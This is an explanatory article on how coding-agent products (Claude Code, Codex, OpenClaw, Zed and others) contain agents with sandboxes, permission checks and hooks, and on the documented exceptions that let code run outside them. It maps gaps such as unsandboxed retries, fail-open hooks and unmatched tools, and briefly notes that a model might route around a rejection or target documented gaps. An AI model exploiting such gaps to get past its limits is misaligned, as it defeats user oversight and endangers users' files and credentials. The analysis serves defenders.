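# Built-in exceptions to AI agent containment: hooks, plugins, custom commands and auto-approved tools

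## What contains an AI agent, and what counts as a deliberate exception

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that acts on what the model writes. The program runs commands, edits files, opens web pages and sends the results back to the model. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do this on a developer's computer, where a wrong command can delete work or send private files to a stranger. Vendors therefore use containment, which means limits on what an agent can affect. These limits are meant to hold whatever the model writes.

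The same products ship features that run code outside those limits on purpose. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. Tool servers are separate programs that offer the agent extra tools, plugins are installable packages that can bundle both, and auto-approval lets some actions go ahead without asking the user. Vendors describe these features in their manuals. Because of them, "the agent runs in a sandbox" is less informative than it sounds, and working out how much less requires knowing which part of the system contains the agent.

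### One tool call, from request to result

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program that turns that text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists its duties as assembling each request to the model, carrying out the tool calls that come back, determining which actions need a person's approval, and recovering from failures.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a small job from start to finish. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness sends the model that sentence, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model's reply names a tool (the shell) and an argument (the command that runs the project's tests). Nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness checks the call against its rules and, if they allow it, starts the command as a process. It then collects the output, which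 shows three failures, and sends it back to the model. The model's next calls are to read two files, then to edit one of them and rerun the tests. The harness handles each call the same way. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

If the rules forbid a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the output. It then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

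Joshi treats the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision". Containment depends on this arrangement, because the model can touch a file only through code that somebody else wrote, and that code can check, refuse or confine the action. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) places permission checks, policy rules and human approval before a tool runs, and steps such as cleaning up the output afterwards.

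The harness also starts programs without a tool call from the model. A hook runs when a session reaches a certain point, and a local tool server runs because a settings file lists it. A limit that applies only to the model's tool calls can therefore miss both.

Harnesses vary widely in how much they check. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that every design has to address safety and permissions, even if the choice is to have almost no safeguards. At one end, mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline of about 100 lines, limits cost and the number of steps. At the other, Codex combines policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms.

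### Three layers of containment

Containment can sit in three places, and products combine them. The table takes Claude Code as its example.

| Layer | Who enforces it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | The harness, before a tool runs | The model's tool calls: shell commands, file edits, web fetches, calls to tool servers | Whatever an approved command does once it is running |
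| Sandbox around individual commands | The operating system, while the command runs | Shell commands and the processes they start | The harness's own file and web tools, hooks, local tool servers |
| Container or virtual machine around the whole harness | The operating system or virtual machine outside the harness | The harness and everything it starts inside | Data that can leave over permitted network connections, and any shared folder the agent can write to |

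A permission check is easy to mistake for a sandbox because both can appear to put a boundary around the project folder. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks the user before its file tools read or write outside that folder. Anthropic says this boundary is only a prompt, and a shell command that the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can". The harness checks a command's text before running it, but the command can do more than its text suggests. Under Joshi's standard, which Joshi's own harness does not meet, a harness should run a command without asking only if it interprets the command exactly as the shell will.

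Anthropic explains that the operating system enforces a sandbox by blocking forbidden actions when a command attempts them. Nothing has to predict what the command will do, so the boundary holds "regardless of what the model chose to run". Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and it cannot connect to an outside host until someone or something approves that host.

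But this sandbox contains only shell commands. The file tools run inside the harness, under permission rules. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* warns that the file tools and the shell reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. For example, a rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a secrets file does not stop the built-in Read tool from opening it.

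The outermost layer avoids the problem by enclosing the harness itself. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, file tools, tool servers and hooks all fall inside the boundary when the whole Claude Code process runs in a container or a virtual machine. The same page offers a lighter option, a "sandbox runtime" that wraps the entire process in Seatbelt or bubblewrap, which the per-command sandbox also uses. This layer is therefore distinguished more by what it encloses than by the strength of its technology. Strength still varies, since a dedicated virtual machine has its own kernel (the core of the operating system), while Anthropic rates the isolation of ordinary containers as "setup dependent".

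The layers a user has depend on the product and its settings. Codex applies its per-command sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code leaves its sandbox off until the user turns it on, and its interactive terminal sessions start in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. OpenCode, another coding assistant that runs locally, has no sandbox. OpenCode's *Security* says its permission prompts are meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing and are not designed to provide isolation.

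A permission check contains an agent in a weaker sense than the other two layers do. A rule that forbids an action outright holds whatever the model decides, provided the harness recognizes the action. But an approval prompt is only as reliable as the user's attention, and a classifier is only as reliable as its judgment. Anthropic calls its classifier a per-action control, not an isolation boundary.

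### Three reasons to contain an agent

The most ordinary reason is that models make mistakes. For example, an agent might misread a path and delete the wrong folder. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test by Ruan and colleagues in which even the safest agent made severe errors with its tools 23.9% of the time, according to the testers' own evaluator. Current models are much more capable, so that figure is a poor guide to how often they fail, but the test does show how easily an error in a model's text can lead to damage on a machine.

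Prompt injection happens when a model follows text in a file, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction from its user. A coding agent reads a lot of text by strangers, in bug reports, documentation and other people's code. Nothing in a model's input reliably separates instructions from material to work on. Greshake and colleagues, quoted by Hegelich and colleagues, observed in 2023 that such applications "blur the line between data and instructions". Software Mansion's *Security* repeats a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison that a setup is dangerous when a single run has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent on a developer's laptop can easily have all three, and a sandbox that blocks the network removes the third for commands that run inside it.

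Finally, a model may pursue something its user did not want, even with no attacker involved. This can happen on a small scale when a model receives the rejection message and looks for another approach. Doing so is usually helpful, but the new approach may defeat the purpose of the rule. OpenAI presents its sandbox as an answer to this concern. Users "aren't just trusting the agent's intentions", because the limits apply regardless of those intentions.

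A single boundary can guard against all of these threats, but a publicly documented exception matters much more when someone or something is deliberately trying to get past it. A careless model finds a gap by accident, while an attacker who writes injected text can read the vendor's manual first and target the gap. In principle, a capable model with its own aim can do the same.

### Ambient authority

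The potential harm depends on what the agent can access. Ambient authority is access that a program has because of who runs it, whether or not its task needs that access.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct the spelling in one file on a laptop. The task requires only that file, but the harness runs under the developer's account, which can probably also open the keys for logging in to remote servers, the company's cloud logins and the token for publishing software packages. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

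Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program should run with the least set of privileges its job requires. Hegelich and colleagues argue that coding agents routinely invert this principle. They also cite Norm Hardy's "confused deputy" of 1988, a program that serves two masters, carries some authority from each, and "has no way to keep them apart". In a coding agent, the two masters are the developer and whoever wrote the text that the agent just read.

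The same paper cites a case from late 2026. A defense contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrator credentials to the Pentagon's unclassified network, and over two months the agent sent logins, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

A per-command sandbox reduces ambient authority but does not remove it. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can still read most of the computer, including credential files, unless the user lists the files to protect. The hooks and local tool servers that the harness starts outside the sandbox run, as Anthropic tells users, "with your full access".

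### What makes an exception an escape hatch

Anthropic already uses the phrase for one feature. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes an "intentional escape hatch mechanism" that can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The phrase suits a much wider family of features, if it has a definition tight enough to exclude bugs. An escape hatch is something in an agent product that meets three conditions:

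- The vendor documents it.
- The vendor intends it.
- It gives some code or action more access than the limit it sits beside.

A deliberate exception must be documented so that users can find it and plan around it. An intended but undocumented exception would instead be a backdoor. Intent is a separate condition because a flaw also appears in public documents once someone discloses it. A useful test for access is whether the limit still applies to the code concerned.

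Whether a feature is an escape hatch depends on which limit is meant. For example, a hook can run with the user's full rights while the per-command sandbox is on. Anthropic documents this behavior and built the product that way, and the sandbox does not restrict the hook, so the hook meets all three conditions for an escape hatch from the sandbox. If the whole harness runs in a virtual machine, the hook still escapes the sandbox, but the virtual machine restricts it like everything else inside. The hook is therefore not an escape hatch from the virtual machine.

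A bug that lets a process out of a sandbox may give it the same access as the hook. But that access is unintended, so the bug is a software flaw, and the normal response is to fix it. GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records a flaw of this general kind in OpenClaw, another agent program. A guard meant to keep the model from changing protected settings did not cover all of them, and the advisory points to a code change in the project.

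Intent is less clear-cut than this suggests, because the vendor declares it. Vulners' *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* presents OpenClaw's advisory on plugins running commands as a clarification, on the grounds that plugins are trusted code and already have the same privileges as OpenClaw itself. OpenClaw's *Trust model* goes further and lists common findings that are "not vulnerabilities by design". Publishing these positions is reasonable and prevents some argument, but it also means that a vendor can settle whether a behavior is a flaw by writing down that it is not. The user's exposure is the same either way, though a flaw should eventually be fixed, while a deliberate exception stays until the vendor redesigns it or the user turns it off.

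In a misconfiguration, the software works as its makers intended, but the user has set it up wrongly. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a mild example. If the user's settings file is not in the expected place, the runtime still starts with its built-in limits, and the user may believe that stricter rules are in force. Anthropic warns that starting without errors does not prove the settings took effect. This mismatch is not an escape hatch, because nobody designed it as a feature.

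The hardest case to classify is a setting that adds one writable folder to the sandbox. The vendor intends and documents it, and it gives commands more access than they had before. But it widens the sandbox rather than making an exception to it, because the operating system still blocks every sandboxed command, and every process it starts, from writing anywhere else. Both vendors prefer this to an exception where it is sufficient. Anthropic recommends adding a path rather than taking a whole tool out of the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises narrow writable folders for places where the user deliberately works.

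Write access is riskier in some folders than in others, because some hold files that other programs later run or take settings from, such as the scripts that run whenever a new terminal window opens. A sandboxed command that can write to such a folder can leave instructions for an unsandboxed program, and Anthropic warns that overly broad write access can lead to wider access in this way. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to most of the harness's own settings and hook files, even in folders the user has made writable.

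## Commands that may run outside the sandbox

Some commands cannot work inside a sandbox. Docker does not run in Claude Code's sandbox at all, and other tools need a folder or network host that the sandbox blocks. Vendors handle this by letting the model request a retry outside the sandbox. They may also let the user list commands that always run outside it, or give a tool elevated rights temporarily. Some harnesses also continue without a sandbox if they cannot start one.

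In all four cases, the command has roughly the same access as the account that runs the harness. The designs differ in who triggers the exception and who, if anyone, approves it.

### A failed command and its retry

Suppose a Claude Code user has turned on the sandbox and asks the agent to switch to another branch. The harness runs `git checkout` inside the sandbox. The new branch has a different version of a file that the sandbox protects, so the operating system blocks the write and git stops with an error. The harness sends that error to the model. If the sandbox had blocked a network connection, the harness would also have named the host.

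According to Anthropic, the model then analyzes the failure and may retry the command with a parameter that asks to run it outside the sandbox. The retry is a new tool call and goes through the permission check like any other. If the check approves it, the command runs without the sandbox's file and network limits. For this git failure, Anthropic advises the user to approve the retry or run the command in another terminal.

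Who approves a retry outside the sandbox depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In auto mode, another model, acting as a classifier, evaluates the command. Auto mode is the starting mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, so the classifier is the usual approver there. `dontAsk` mode denies the retry, while `bypassPermissions` lets it run without a prompt. An earlier version of Anthropic's manual described retries as requiring "user permission to execute".

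If a permission rule lets a command run without asking, it also approves an unsandboxed retry of that command, though the user may well have written the rule with the sandboxed command in mind. Anthropic offers a second rule that forces a prompt for unsandboxed retries. It overrides the first rule and works even in `bypassPermissions` mode.

The `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting controls the retry and is on by default. When it is off, which the settings panel calls "Strict sandbox mode", the harness ignores the model's request to leave the sandbox. As of version 2.1.285, a project's settings file can no longer turn the setting back on if users have turned it off in their own settings. Strict mode does not affect commands on the exclusion list, and it does not help if the sandbox never started.

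*Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a similar arrangement in a coding agent from the data company Snowflake. The sandbox is experimental and off by default. A setting with the same name and default as Claude Code's lets the agent ask to run a command on the host, meaning the user's machine outside the sandbox, and the user gets a prompt. By default, Cortex Code's sandbox lets commands read every file and, unlike Claude Code's, reach every network domain. Leaving it therefore gives a command less additional access than in Claude Code, mainly the ability to write to locations the sandbox blocks.

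OpenAI notes that a shell call in Codex can include a request for wider sandbox permissions. By default, the request goes to the user, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Once someone approves it, the session's permission profile, a named set of file and network rules, does not govern the command, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language page on permissions, gives the same defaults for the ChatGPT desktop app. The app's menu does not show the full-access mode or the mode that sends requests to an automatic reviewer until the user enables them in settings.

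Turning off approval prompts has different effects in Codex and Claude Code. If a Codex user sets approvals to "never" and keeps the sandbox, the agent does what it can within the sandbox. In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, the agent can run commands outside the sandbox without asking. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode is closer to Codex's "never".

The agent built into the code editor Zed must give a reason whenever it requests more access. Zed shows the reason in the prompt and advises users to check that it makes sense. This should help catch honest mistakes, but a model following injected text can also write a plausible reason. The user can approve the request for one action, for the rest of the conversation, or always. Zed saves "always" answers as settings, and the only documented setting for unsandboxed commands turns off the sandbox for all of the agent's terminal commands. Choosing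 "always" for one build script therefore probably lets every later terminal command run outside the sandbox.

### Commands that the user excludes in advance

In Claude Code, users can exclude commands from the sandbox by adding a pattern to `excludedCommands`. Matching commands run outside the sandbox without first having to fail inside it. The model still chooses when to run them, and the permission check still applies. Read-only commands and commands that an existing rule allows run without a prompt, and in auto mode the classifier reviews the others.

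Models often chain several commands on one line, and the line runs outside the sandbox only if every command on it matches a command the user has excluded. If the user has excluded Docker Compose, for example, a line that installs npm packages and then builds with Docker Compose stays inside. A script that calls Docker internally also stays inside, because the harness compares only the text of the call.

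Strict matching does not limit what an excluded tool does once it is running. Docker Compose, for example, takes its instructions from a project file that the agent can edit. Anthropic warns that with such a tool the model can end up choosing what runs outside the sandbox, so it recommends narrow patterns.

Snowflake's Cortex Code also has a list of commands that may run outside the sandbox. The list is empty by default, and Snowflake's example adds Docker and kubectl, the command-line tool for managing Kubernetes clusters. OpenAI lets Codex users set rules that allow a command to run outside the sandbox, prompt the user first or forbid it, depending on how the command begins. OpenAI says such a rule is "often a better fit than broadly expanding access".

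### Elevated tools

In OpenClaw, the exception applies to a tool instead of a command. The sandbox is off by default. When it is on, OpenClaw's main process stays on the host and tools run in a separate environment, by default a Docker container with no network access. The `tools.elevated` setting, which OpenClaw describes as "an explicit escape hatch", lets the shell tool run outside the container.

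A person can turn on elevation with an instruction in a chat message, either for that message or for the whole session. The configuration can also turn it on by default. OpenClaw checks the sender against a list of people who may use elevation. The configured approval rules still apply to each command at the ordinary levels of elevation, but OpenClaw skips them at the "full" level.

While elevation lasts, everything the model runs through the shell tool runs on the host, including commands that would have worked in the container. The model does not have to request anything, and no command has to fail first. This exception is therefore broader than a retry, though a person has to start it. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, elevation covers only the shell tool and cannot override a sandbox that OpenClaw's policy for a "creator role" requires.

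### When the sandbox cannot start

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox depends on bubblewrap, which the user may not have installed. If a required program is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without sandboxing by default. This always applies on Windows, unless the user runs Claude Code inside Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit at startup instead.

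Neither the model nor the user triggers this exception. Each command still goes through the permission check, but nobody is asked to approve running it without the sandbox. Anthropic's earlier manual mentions a warning, but a user who misses it will have a settings file that lists the sandbox as enabled while the agent's commands run without one. This seems the easiest of the four exceptions to overlook, and the current manual includes a short test to check that the sandbox works.

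If bubblewrap is missing or cannot create a sandbox, Zed may run the command without one and put a warning in the tool's output. On Windows without WSL, it uses the ordinary shell. This default is surprisingly lenient for a sandbox that Zed designed to withstand a motivated attacker with full control over the project's files.

Codex is stricter. OpenAI says that on macOS, Codex refuses to run a command "instead of silently running it unsandboxed" if the sandbox cannot enforce the selected policy. On Linux and Windows, it refuses policies that it cannot support. If bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Codex tries a bundled substitute and warns the user at startup. OpenClaw also stops with an error when the default container image for its sandbox is missing. When a tool refuses to run, the user has to repair the setup before the agent can do anything useful.

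### The five products compared

The table lists what each vendor documents. "Standing exception" means one that the user sets up in advance.

| Product | Sandbox by default | Who triggers an exit | Who approves it | Standing exception | If the sandbox cannot run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | The model, after a failure | The user in manual mode, a classifier in auto mode | List of excluded commands | Runs commands unsandboxed, unless set to exit |
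| Codex | On | The model, in a shell call | The user, unless set to automatic review | Rules for how a command begins | Refuses policies it cannot enforce |
| Cortex Code | Off | The model | The user | List of excluded commands, empty by default | No separate rule in the sandbox manual |
| OpenClaw | Off | An authorized person, or the configuration | Configured approval rules, skipped at the "full" level | Elevation as the default | Stops with an error if the default image is missing |
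| Zed | On where the platform supports it | The agent, with a stated reason | The user | Setting that turns the sandbox off for the agent's terminal | May run commands unsandboxed, with a warning |

Claude Code and Cortex Code are the most similar in how they let commands run outside the sandbox. Both sandboxes are off by default, so anyone who relies on one has chosen to turn it on, and is perhaps more likely than most users to look at the other settings. Codex and Zed users may never have thought about the sandbox, so the vendor's defaults matter more to them.

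### Adding a path instead of excluding a tool

Many failures can be fixed without running the command outside the sandbox. Suppose kubectl fails because it needs to write to its own folder in the user's home directory. Excluding kubectl from the sandbox would fix this, but it would also give kubectl access to the rest of the user's files and an unrestricted network connection. Anthropic recommends the narrower `allowWrite` setting, which lets the user add only that folder and keeps every other limit in place. If the tool also needs a network host, the user can allow that host separately.

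Every sandboxed command can use a path added to the sandbox. If kubectl's folder is added, a test script can change kubectl's files, which it could not do while kubectl was excluded from the sandbox and the folder was blocked. Adding the path is usually still better than excluding the command, because an excluded command can reach everything the user's account can.

Claude Code has a narrower grant for network access, which applies to a single command. In auto mode, the model names the hosts that the command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Access to an approved host ends when the command ends.

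When a sandbox rule is too strict and no narrower grant is available, routine work can end up running outside the sandbox, without its protection. In Zed, no approval lets a sandboxed command write to the `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's history and settings. Zed blocks these writes because Git can run programs named in those settings. To commit its work from the terminal, an agent therefore has to leave the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox limits the same risk more narrowly, by blocking writes to Git's hooks and configuration while allowing ordinary commits.

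Some permissions are much wider than they look. For example, Docker receives instructions through a socket that appears in settings as a single file path, but Anthropic warns that access to it "effectively grants access to the host system". OpenClaw blocks access to that socket from inside its containers by default.

OpenAI takes the narrower approach for its own staff. The configuration in *Running Codex safely* adds a standard development folder to the places where Codex may write, and prohibits the mode with no sandbox.

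### A feature in one product, a vulnerability in another

OpenClaude is an open-source coding agent that works with models from several providers. In 2026 the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed a flaw in OpenClaude, CVE-2026-42074, that closely resembles the retry Anthropic documents as a feature. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-42074 Detail*, OpenClaude's sandbox should have confined an untrusted model, but the model could exempt its own commands, and the project patched the flaw in version 0.5.1. GitLab listed the advisory in *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) on May 12, three weeks before NIST published its entry. GitHub rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

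OpenClaude allowed unsandboxed commands unless the user turned them off, and Claude Code and Cortex Code do the same. The default setting therefore does not explain why they were treated differently.

The approval step is a more plausible explanation. Cortex Code prompts the user before a command leaves the sandbox, as does Claude Code in manual mode. GitHub scored the OpenClaude flaw as requiring no user action and listed missing authentication for a critical function as one of the flaw's two categories. Both suggest that nobody had to approve the exemption, although NIST's entry does not describe how OpenClaude's permission check handled such a request. But approval cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Code also retries commands outside the sandbox without asking in `bypassPermissions` mode or when a matching rule exists. In those cases the user chose the mode or wrote the rule,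 and Anthropic's manual describes the consequence.

The stated trust model explains the rest. NIST's entry calls the model "an untrusted principal per the project's own threat model". A project that tells users not to trust the model cannot consistently let it decide whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic also promises that its sandbox holds regardless of what the model chooses to run. The retry is compatible with that promise only if someone or something other than the model decides which commands may run outside the sandbox. In manual mode a person decides, and in auto mode a second model does. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the decision rests only on the user's earlier choice to stop being asked.

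OpenClaude's exception was a flaw because of the trust model, and a working approval step would probably have kept it a feature. An exception therefore counts as an escape hatch only if the vendor intends both that it exist and that a particular party be able to use it. OpenClaude's developers evidently built a way out of the sandbox on purpose, but judging by their threat model, they did not mean to let an untrusted model make the final decision to use it.

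Even the security consultancy NCC Group found it "challenging", before its research on coding agents, to tell which attacks vendors considered "by design" and which crossed a boundary they would fix. However vendors classify an attack, users need to know whether the model can run a command outside the sandbox without anyone approving that command. This can happen in Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode when the sandbox is on and the retry setting is at its default.

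## Hooks: code the harness runs automatically

Hooks are code that the harness runs automatically at certain points, such as before a tool call or at the end of a reply. The user, the project or an installed extension supplies the code. Most of the exceptions so far begin instead with a command that the model issues.

People use hooks for actions that must happen every time. A coding agent usually also reads a file of standing instructions, but the model may not follow them. webchick, who proposed hooks for a Drupal project, describes such a file as more of a suggestion. Typical hooks reformat each file the agent edits, log its commands, or notify the user when it is waiting. Others block commands the user considers dangerous, so hooks can be part of an agent's containment even though they run outside the sandbox.

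### From event to decision

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events at which Claude Code can run a hook. Some occur once per session, some once per turn, and some at every tool call. Others follow a change, such as an edit to a settings file or a switch to another model.

To set up a hook, the user picks an event and names a handler, which is the code to run. Two optional filters narrow when it runs. For tool calls, a matcher checks the tool's name, and a condition can also check the arguments.

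Anthropic gives the example of a hook that blocks destructive delete commands. Suppose the model outputs the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Before running the command, the harness raises an event called `PreToolUse`. The command meets both of the hook's requirements: the matcher names the shell tool, and the condition requires an `rm` command. If the command had been `npm test`, it would have failed the condition and the harness would have skipped the hook.

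The handler is a short shell script. The harness starts it and passes it a description of the call. The script finds the text `rm -rf` in the command and prints the decision "deny" with a reason. The harness blocks the call and shows the model the reason.

If the command had been `rm file.txt`, the script would have ended without printing anything. Anthropic writes that "staying silent doesn't approve" the call. The harness instead passes it to the ordinary permission check, where the outcome depends on the user's rules and permission mode.

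A `PreToolUse` hook can also allow a call, have the harness ask the user, or defer the call. Deferring works only in non-interactive sessions, where it pauses the agent until another program supplies an answer. If several hooks return different decisions, the harness applies the most restrictive. From most to least restrictive, the order is deny, defer, ask, allow. But the hooks run in parallel and all finish, so Anthropic warns users not to rely on one hook's denial to prevent another's side effects.

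### Five types of handler

Most hooks run a shell command, but Claude Code supports four other types of handler.

| Handler | Where it runs | What it can access |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | A new process on the machine that runs the harness | Everything the user's account can access |
| Web request | A server at an address the user configures | The event data that the harness sends, and whatever that server can access |
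| Tool server call | A tool server that the user has already configured | Whatever that server can access |
| Model prompt | A Claude model, in a single call | The prompt and the event data |
| Subagent | A second agent, for up to 50 turns | Tools such as those for reading and searching files |

The last two types suit decisions that need judgment, such as whether the agent has finished its task. Anthropic calls subagent hooks experimental and recommends shell commands for production use.

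Shell commands are the only type of hook that works on all 33 events, and they have the most direct access to the user's machine. Anthropic warns that they run "with your full user permissions" and can change or delete any file the user's account can access. They also inherit most of the harness's environment variables, where developers often keep login tokens.

Command hooks run outside Claude Code's sandbox even when it is on. The timeline in Agent Safehouse's *Claude Code* places hooks in version 1.0.38 and the sandbox later, in version 2.0.24. Anthropic therefore left hooks as they were when it added the sandbox, rather than exempting them from an existing one.

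A web request hook raises a different concern because it sends the details of each matching event to another program. In Anthropic's example, that program is a logging service on the same machine, but it can also be a remote server. A setting can restrict these hooks to approved addresses.

### Hooks as guards and as exceptions

The script in the delete example only has to read one command and print a decision, but it can access everything the developer's account can. Here, the code that checks the agent has the ambient authority described earlier. The script must be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could edit it could remove the check, but this doesn't require giving the script the user's full access.

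The files that define hooks also need protection. Claude Code normally picks up changes to them during a session, so anyone who can edit them may be able to add code that runs outside the sandbox. In an interactive session, the harness does not run hooks defined in settings files until the user has trusted the folder.

Some hooks don't change what the agent does. One of Anthropic's examples logs each shell command after it runs, and another sends a desktop notification when the agent needs the user. But a logging script has the same access as any other command hook, so a malicious or badly written one could do more than log.

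`PreToolUse` hooks run before the harness checks the permission mode. If a hook denies a call, the denial holds even in `bypassPermissions` mode, so a user cannot get around the hook by switching modes. A hook can also apply logic that would be hard to write as a permission rule, such as checking the web addresses in a command against a list.

If a hook allows a call, the user may see no prompt, but the hook can't override a rule that forbids the call or requires a prompt. A separate event, `PermissionRequest`, lets a hook answer a prompt on the user's behalf. Anthropic's example approves only the agent's request to leave planning mode. With an empty matcher, the same hook would approve every tool permission prompt, including prompts for file writes and shell commands.

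Hooks cannot approve some requests. Claude Code does not run `PermissionRequest` hooks when a sandboxed command asks for network access. A tool server can also mark a tool as requiring the user's involvement, and a hook cannot skip the prompt for that tool.

A hook can also rewrite a call before it runs. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* suggests using this to clean up data, redirect file paths or insert credentials. Inserting a credential at this stage could keep it out of the text the model writes.

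If a hook rewrites a call after it has been reviewed, the call that runs is not the one that was approved. In auto mode, Claude Code can therefore deny a call that a hook has changed. The model may then submit the changed version for review. If it repeats that version exactly in its next response, the harness ignores any further rewriting, so the call that runs is the one the classifier reviewed. Anthropic says that command hooks can change shell commands and file edits without this denial in interactive terminal sessions connected directly to its service, though the denial may still appear in some cases.

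Hooks can alter information as well as actions. One event lets a hook replace a tool's result before the model reads it. Another lets a hook change the text of the agent's replies on the user's screen, while the saved transcript keeps the original. Both are useful for removing secrets, but a badly written or malicious hook could mislead the model about what a tool did, or the user about what the model wrote.

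### How a blocking hook can fail

Once a hook returns a denial, the denial is firm, but several things can prevent the hook from returning one. Anthropic warns most directly about the condition that decides whether a hook runs. To apply this condition, the harness has to work out which commands a line of text will run. If it cannot tell, it runs the hook as a precaution. Anthropic still calls the filter "best-effort" and advises users to enforce hard limits with permission rules instead.

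However, permission rules for shell commands also match text, and Anthropic says that a rule forbidding a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends the sandbox for firm file and network limits. The sandbox limits the model's shell commands, but hooks still run outside it.

Errors in the hook itself are probably a more common problem. A program reports how it ended with a number called an exit code. Claude Code blocks a tool call if the hook's exit code is 2. With most other codes, the call continues unless the hook printed a valid decision to deny it. These include 1, the usual code for failure on Unix systems, so a security script that crashes will normally let the call through. A mistyped path to the script has the same effect, because the script never starts. If a command hook runs past its time limit, ten minutes by default, the harness cancels it and sends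 the call to the ordinary permission check.

Since version 2.1.295, users have been able to make the harness block the action when a command or web request hook fails, but they must turn this on for each hook. Without this setting, some failing hooks on Windows block the call only if Claude Code cannot find Git Bash, a shell that comes with Git for Windows. Installing Git for Windows can therefore cause these hooks to let calls through when they fail.

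Anthropic chose a stricter default in two other cases. Anthropic explains that developers who build agents with its Agent SDK can write hooks as functions in their own programs. The harness blocks a tool call if one of those functions takes too long to check it. The harness also blocks a switch to another model if a command hook takes too long to check the switch. The lenient default for tool calls keeps a broken formatter or logger from stopping all work, but it is a poor choice for a hook that enforces a security policy.

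Command hooks can also run in the background while the agent keeps working. A background hook cannot block an action, because the action has already gone ahead. The setting that blocks an action when a hook fails has no effect on background hooks, and the harness generally does not enforce a time limit on them. Running a hook in the background does not reduce its access to the user's files.

Finally, an action may never trigger the hook that was meant to check it. A hook that matches only the file-editing tools does not run when the agent changes a file through the shell. A hook that matches only the Bash tool does not run when the agent uses PowerShell on Windows. `PreToolUse` hooks also do not run when the user mentions a file with an `@` sign, because the harness inserts the file's contents into the prompt without a tool call. For that case, Anthropic suggests a permission rule or a setting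 that turns the insertion off.

Other harnesses also have hooks, including OpenAI's Codex, as a commenter on webchick's proposal points out. Support can vary between versions of the same product. *Cursor CLI hooks*, a forum thread started by a user of the coding tool Cursor, reports that its command-line version ran only some of the available hooks. The user had asked Claude to examine the installed program, and Claude found working hooks before and after shell commands and tool server calls, and after file edits, but concluded that others had not been implemented. This is one user's account of one version, but the problem is easy to miss because a guard attached to an event that never occurs looks the same in a settings file as one that works.

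### Hooks inside the harness process

The harness runs a command hook as a separate program, passing it data and reading the result. On September 3, 2026, Alice Poteat, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed hooks that would run as functions inside Claude Code's own process. She said the community's response would probably decide whether the feature shipped. *Claude Code Function Hooks*, by Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, examined an early version that was already in release 2.1.260 but switched off by default.

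By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation covered function hooks as part of the product. A plugin that uses them is called a "mod". According to Anthropic, mods can draw in the interface as well as act on events, and the older types of hook still work alongside them.

In the September preview, a function hook wrapped around the harness's own behavior. The harness gave the hook the event and a way to continue. The hook could let the event continue unchanged, alter it first, edit the result afterwards, or stop the event and return its own answer. A command hook, by contrast, needs two events to act both before and after a tool call.

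The main thing a function hook gains is access to the session. A command hook can already use the user's files and start other programs, but it can answer the harness only through its output and exit code, and it cannot make the harness run a tool. In the preview, Claude Fast found that function hooks could do much more:

- add tools for the model to use, and change the descriptions of existing ones
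- rewrite sections of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives
- submit a new prompt once the session was idle, or stop the current turn
- query a model through the session's own login
- call a tool server over the harness's existing connection, without a permission prompt

The last item removes a check that would often apply if the model made the same call. According to the preview's documentation, the plugin's call counted as its own permission unless a higher-priority hook overrode it. A user who has written rules for which calls the model may make to a tool server might not expect a plugin to use that server without a permission prompt.

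In other respects, the preview's function hooks were more tightly controlled than command hooks. They had no direct access to the computer and had to request files, network connections and other programs through a single interface. The harness did not load code that used this interface irregularly, so a user could list what a plugin would call before running it. A higher-priority plugin could also withhold parts of the interface from lower-priority ones.

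This made a plugin's access easier to see, but did not necessarily reduce it. Plugins could use the interface to access files and the network and to start programs. Poteat wrote that "our prerogative is not to restrict what plugins can do" and left restrictions to an organization's administrators. Restrictions on plugins also did not apply to the agent. In a community member's test, an administrator-style hook denied other plugins access to files, but the model's own tool could still write a file.

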